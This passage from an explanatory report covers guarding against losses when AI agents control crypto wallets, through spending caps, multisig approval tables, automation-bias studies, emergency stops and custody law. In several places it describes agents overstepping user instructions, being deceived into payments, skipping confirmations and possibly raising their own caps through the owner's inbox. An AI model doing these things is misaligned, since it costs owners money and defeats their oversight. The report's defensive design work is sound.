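A daily cap lets an owner calculate the largest possible loss without estimating how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Let *C* be the cap per calendar day, and *D* the number of days from the first bad payment until someone revokes the agent's access. Then

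loss ≤ *C* × (⌈*D*⌉ + 1),

where ⌈*D*⌉ means *D* rounded up to a whole number. The extra day is there because a theft can begin shortly before midnight, when a full day's allowance may still be available, and continue as soon as the cap resets.

With a cap of $50,000 per calendar day and 36 hours until access ends, *D* is 1.5 and the maximum loss is $50,000 × 3 = $150,000, because 36 hours can touch three calendar days, such as from 18:00 on Monday to 06:00 on Wednesday. A cap on any 24-hour period, like Circle's, doesn't reset at midnight, so the maximum loss falls to *C* × ⌈*D*⌉, or $100,000.

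An owner can also use the formula to choose the cap. Someone who could bear to lose $60,000, and might take two days to notice a theft and revoke access, should allow no more than $20,000 per calendar day. An owner who could revoke access faster could set a higher cap for the same risk.

The calculation assumes that a single cap covers every way to obtain a signature. If the agent has wallets on five blockchains, each with a separate cap of the same size, the possible loss is five times as large. Old token approvals can also allow losses beyond the cap, because the approved spenders don't need a new signature. The owner has to cancel these approvals before relying on the formula, and *D* doesn't end until every approval the agent has made is gone too.

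A dollar cap also works only if assets are priced correctly. If an oracle wrongly prices a $2,000 token at $1, as happened with cbETH at Moonwell, a $50,000 cap would let through $100 million worth of tokens, if the wallet holds that many. A cap in units of a token doesn't need a price, but the owner then has to set a separate cap for each asset.

Finally, the agent must not be able to raise the cap. Circle emails a code to confirm changes to a wallet's spending policy, but warns that an agent with access to the owner's inbox can log in for the owner and perform every wallet operation. Such an agent could presumably also use an emailed code to raise its own cap, so an assistant that reads its owner's email shouldn't have a wallet controlled from the same inbox.

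## Who should approve a large transfer, and what happens after a mistake?

A spending cap limits what an agent can lose on its own. For larger payments, the owner has to decide who else must approve them and how long they should wait, depending on the amount and whether the owner could get it back. A company can easily undo a $50,000 transfer between its own wallets, but $50,000 in ether sent to a stranger is probably gone.

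Changes to a wallet's permissions deserve more care than any single payment because they can expose everything in the wallet without moving any money, as Bybit's signers found. A useful rule is to treat such a change as a transfer of the largest sum that could leave because of it.

### A scheme for a $10 million treasury

In this hypothetical example, a company keeps $200,000 in a hot wallet that its AI agent can use, and $9.8 million in a multisig wallet for which five approvers each hold one key.

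| Decision | Approval | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to a listed recipient, with a total of $20,000 in any 24 hours | None, if the signing policy allows it | None |
| Larger payments from the hot wallet to a listed recipient | One employee | 1 hour |
| Up to $1 million from the multisig in any 24 hours, including refills of the hot wallet | Two of five approvers | 24 hours |
| More than $1 million in any 24 hours | Three of five | 48 hours |
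| Adding a recipient to the list | Two of five | 24 hours |
| Raising a cap, replacing an approver, changing the wallet's code or approving a token spender | Three of five | 72 hours |
| Lowering a cap, removing a recipient or cancelling a permission | Any one approver | None |
| Emergency stop | Any one approver, or an automatic monitor | None |

If someone deceives the agent and the company takes two days to notice, the company can lose at most $40,000, or 0.4 per cent of the treasury. If the employee also approves whatever the agent proposes, the thief can empty the hot wallet, which holds 2 per cent of the treasury. The thief can take more only if at least two approvers fail.

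Requiring three approvers for permission changes lets the company replace its approvers even if two of them lose their keys. Requiring four would make deception harder but would make replacement impossible in that case. Changes that reduce the agent's power take effect immediately, because delaying them would only help a thief.

### How well do people check an AI's proposals?

All of this depends on approvers noticing a bad payment, and research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, suggests they may not. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI that were deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent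 when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Other studies found a weaker effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four studies tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. Expertise and a stake in the result seem to help, but the radiologists were experts and still followed a good deal of wrong advice.

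The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra work. An approval screen with a large "Approve" button and a long form for refusals would similarly discourage people from refusing a bad transfer.

Another problem is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they see so many. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and found that how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would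 do. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), many crypto wallet users also treat signing as a routine confirmation.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40 per cent of these seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 per cent. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went ahead.

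The rules failed mainly because people avoided firm ones. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Nobody's own money was at stake, so a finance department should do better. But the result is a reason to put firm refusals in the signing policy, such as no payments to unlisted addresses, rather than send every doubtful case to a person.

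### What makes an approval independent?

Suppose each approver, like the people in Yan's first group, lets through 40 per cent of bad requests. If three approvers judge independently, all three will approve a bad request 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4 per cent, of the time. The extra approvers add almost no protection if all three rely on the same false screen, as at Bybit, where there were at least three signatures but the signers all relied on one website.

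An independent approver needs a separate device that decodes the actual transaction, because a summary written by the agent may describe a different payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action alone may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a payment of $80,000 to a listed supplier looks fine until the approver learns that the company paid the same invoice yesterday.

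The approver also needs a separate source of data, such as the signed contract or a phone number the company already had. A video call is no longer enough. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice described a North Korean campaign that used stolen accounts to invite victims to calls and then played recordings or deepfakes of people they knew. The callers faked technical problems to get victims to install malware, and the campaign stole more than $400 million in 18 months, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026). An approver should call back through a known channel and never install anything to make a call work.

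Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For a payment, the approver could enter the recipient and amount from the original invoice, and ordinary software could compare them with the agent's proposal. An explanation from the agent may increase over-reliance, since the same research finds that explanations can make people more trusting. It also finds that explanations help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

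Finally, the approver needs a reason to refuse. Someone whose manager judges them on how quickly suppliers get paid has little to gain from stopping a payment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests removing incentives to approve by default, moving people between tasks and monitoring for careless approvals. A company could also occasionally send approvers a false request and count how many catch it. This costs little and would measure the company's own error rate, which is more useful than a rate from radiology.

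### Delays and emergency stops

A delay after approval gives other people time to cancel a payment. It helps only if they hear about the payment through a channel the attacker doesn't control and have time to review it. A 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone checks the pending payments, so the company should either count only working hours or pay someone to watch at weekends.

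An emergency stop blocks payments immediately, but it has to act where the money moves. Binance's pause on withdrawals didn't stop the contract the attackers had attached to its wallet. Even a well-placed stop can come late, as it did in the Tectonic theft. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the Cronos team identified the attack after about 36 minutes. The network later rewound 114 minutes, so more than an hour probably passed between detection and the halt. About $9.19 million had left Cronos by then.

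An insider or a thief could abuse the stop. A disgruntled employee, or a thief with one approver's key, could block the payroll and demand money to restore it. A more sophisticated attacker could keep a company from repaying a loan and profit when its collateral is sold. The stop should therefore be able to block payments but never send them, and it should lapse after, say, 24 hours unless two approvers renew it. The company must then make sure that someone responds to the alarm before the stop lapses, because otherwise a thief can wait for it to expire.

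Delays do harm when a quick payment would protect the money. Suppose the company has borrowed $2 million against $3 million worth of ether, and the lending service liquidates loans that exceed 80 per cent of the collateral's value. If ether falls 20 per cent overnight, the collateral is worth $2.4 million and supports a loan of only $1.92 million. Repaying $80,000 at once would prevent liquidation. If the repayment waits for an employee to wake up, a liquidator might repay $1 million of the loan and take $1.05 million of ether, assuming a 5 per cent bonus, costing the company $50,000.

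The company can avoid this by letting the agent repay that one loan without approval, up to the balance of the hot wallet. This is much safer than a general exception for urgent payments, because each dollar repaid reduces the company's debt by a dollar. Some lending contracts let anyone repay anyone else's loan, so the signing policy must specify both the contract and the company's own loan. Repaying is also safer than adding collateral, which the company could lose if someone robbed the lending service.

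### How victims get money back

Hacken counted $1.18 billion in losses in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of which was returned or reversed. Recovery was rare, though, and almost all of that money came from the Liquid Network and Tectonic cases. The other 105 incidents produced only about $4 million. Where operators covered losses themselves, they protected their users but didn't recover the stolen assets.

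On Cronos, the validators, who run the computers that maintain the ledger, restored the ledger to the last block before the attack. This reversed about 92 per cent of the $120.4 million that the attacker had borrowed, but also every other transaction made after that block. A shopkeeper who had handed over goods for one of those payments would have lost the payment, and an exchange that had credited a customer's deposit would have lost the deposit. The Cronos team was still resolving such mismatches in the records with exchanges and other services more than a week later.

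A rollback also needs validators who can agree quickly. Cronos has 33, all of whom joined by invitation, according to Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*, but Bitcoin has no such group.

Issuers of dollar tokens can freeze stolen tokens without changing the ledger's history. A token like Tether's USDT is a smart contract, and the issuer can use it to block an address from moving its tokens. After the Binance theft, Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. By 3 November, Binance reported that $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, about 45 per cent of the loss, according to The Block. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites TRM Labs' estimate that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them.

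Freezing stolen money doesn't return it to its owners. Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* reports that US authorities first obtained a court order to restrain the stolen USDC, and later in November filed a civil claim to forfeit more than $1.1 billion of it. Financial Express' *Binance hack* notes that customers and other parties in several countries may have competing claims to frozen funds. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt, but Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money, so its customers didn't have to wait for the courts. It said on 12 November that it had finished replacing the assets.

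None of this makes payments reversible for an ordinary user. Validators won't reverse a network's transactions over a lost $5,000, and issuers can freeze only their own tokens, and only before the thief swaps them for something else. Binance could call on other companies, the FBI and the Secret Service within minutes, whereas an individual may need days to file a police report. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that dollar tokens remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. If the owner's agent made the payment by mistake, there may be no theft to report. Lobstar Wilde's tokens, for example, went to someone who had asked for money.

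### What custody rules require

In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) governs companies that hold crypto for clients. Article 75 requires a custodian to keep clients' assets separate from its own and to have a policy that minimises the risk of losing assets or keys through fraud, cyberattacks or negligence. The custodian is liable for losses attributable to it, up to the assets' market value when the loss occurred. It isn't liable for events it can show were independent of its service, such as a fault in a blockchain it doesn't control. Under Article 73, a custodian can outsource work but remains fully responsible for it, so using an AI supplier wouldn't remove its liability to clients.

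Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) sets more exact limits. Its 2023 guidelines require trading platforms to keep 98 per cent of clients' crypto in cold storage, with limited exceptions, and to keep seeds and private keys in Hong Kong. Platforms must also have arrangements to compensate clients for the loss of all assets in hot wallets and half of those in cold storage. An August 2025 circular told platforms not to use smart contracts on public blockchains in their cold wallets, which would rule out a wallet like Bybit's.

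The 98 per cent rule might have roughly halved Binance's loss by limiting hot wallets to 2 per cent of assets. Khaleej Times' *Crypto exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion security breach* (2026) puts the assets in Binance's custody at $162.8 billion, based on the exchange's 2025 annual report, and the theft took nearly 4 per cent of that. The limit would also have slowed customers' withdrawals on busy days.

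The United States has no single law on crypto custody. In a joint statement in July 2025, the federal banking regulators said that a bank controls a crypto asset if it can reasonably show that nobody else, including the customer, has enough information to transfer it on their own. The statement made banks responsible for the work of any sub-custodian they use, but created no new supervisory duties. In a May 2025 letter, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency confirmed that national banks may outsource crypto custody if they manage the risks properly.

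Rules on automated decisions mostly address problems other than transfer approval. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A customer might invoke it if a model froze their account, but the article doesn't require a person to check a custodian's transfers. In Hong Kong, a 2024 SFC circular requires human review of language models' output in high-risk uses, and its main example is investment advice. The US banking statement relies on ordinary risk management. A custodian that let an AI agent approve transfers would therefore be judged mainly on whether its controls were adequate.

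### Who pays when a user's own agent errs?

Custody rules offer much less help to someone whose own agent makes a bad trade, because the exchange has carried out an authorised program's instructions. Binance states in its Agent OS documentation that users are solely responsible for supervising their agents and that it isn't liable for losses from the agents' decisions. In its launch announcement, Binance (2026) also requires users to indemnify the company where they or a third party configured the AI tools. Consumer law may limit such terms in some countries.

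Binance has an argument for this division, since it can see the agent's orders but not the information and reasoning behind them, and so often couldn't tell a foolish trade from a bold one. The user also chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides how much money to risk. But Binance designs the connection and its default settings, and is much better placed than most customers to know how agents fail.

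Some of those defaults are good. The agent trades in a separate subaccount that starts empty, and it can never withdraw money to an outside address, so a deceived agent can't send funds directly to a thief, as Grok's wallet did. Users can also press an emergency stop, which disconnects every agent and cancels its orders and positions. If that means closing positions at the market price, using it during a crash would lock in the loss.

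The missing protection is a default limit on trading losses. The OECD's AI-generated summary of press reports classes this as a hazard rather than an incident because the reports mentioned no actual losses. Binance relies partly on confirmation and tells users that the agent will restate each order and wait for a "yes". But its documentation describes the agent itself as asking for confirmation, so if nothing outside the agent enforces the pause, a model that skips the question could trade without permission.

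Confirming every trade also doesn't suit how people want to use such agents. The Block's *Binance Intelligence* reports that more than half of the prompts to Binance AI Pro, a related product, asked the agent to build and run a strategy rather than recommend a trade. Someone who wants a strategy to run overnight will not want to approve each order. For that user, the amount transferred to the subaccount is the only dependable loss limit, and that limit holds only if they don't add funds after every loss.
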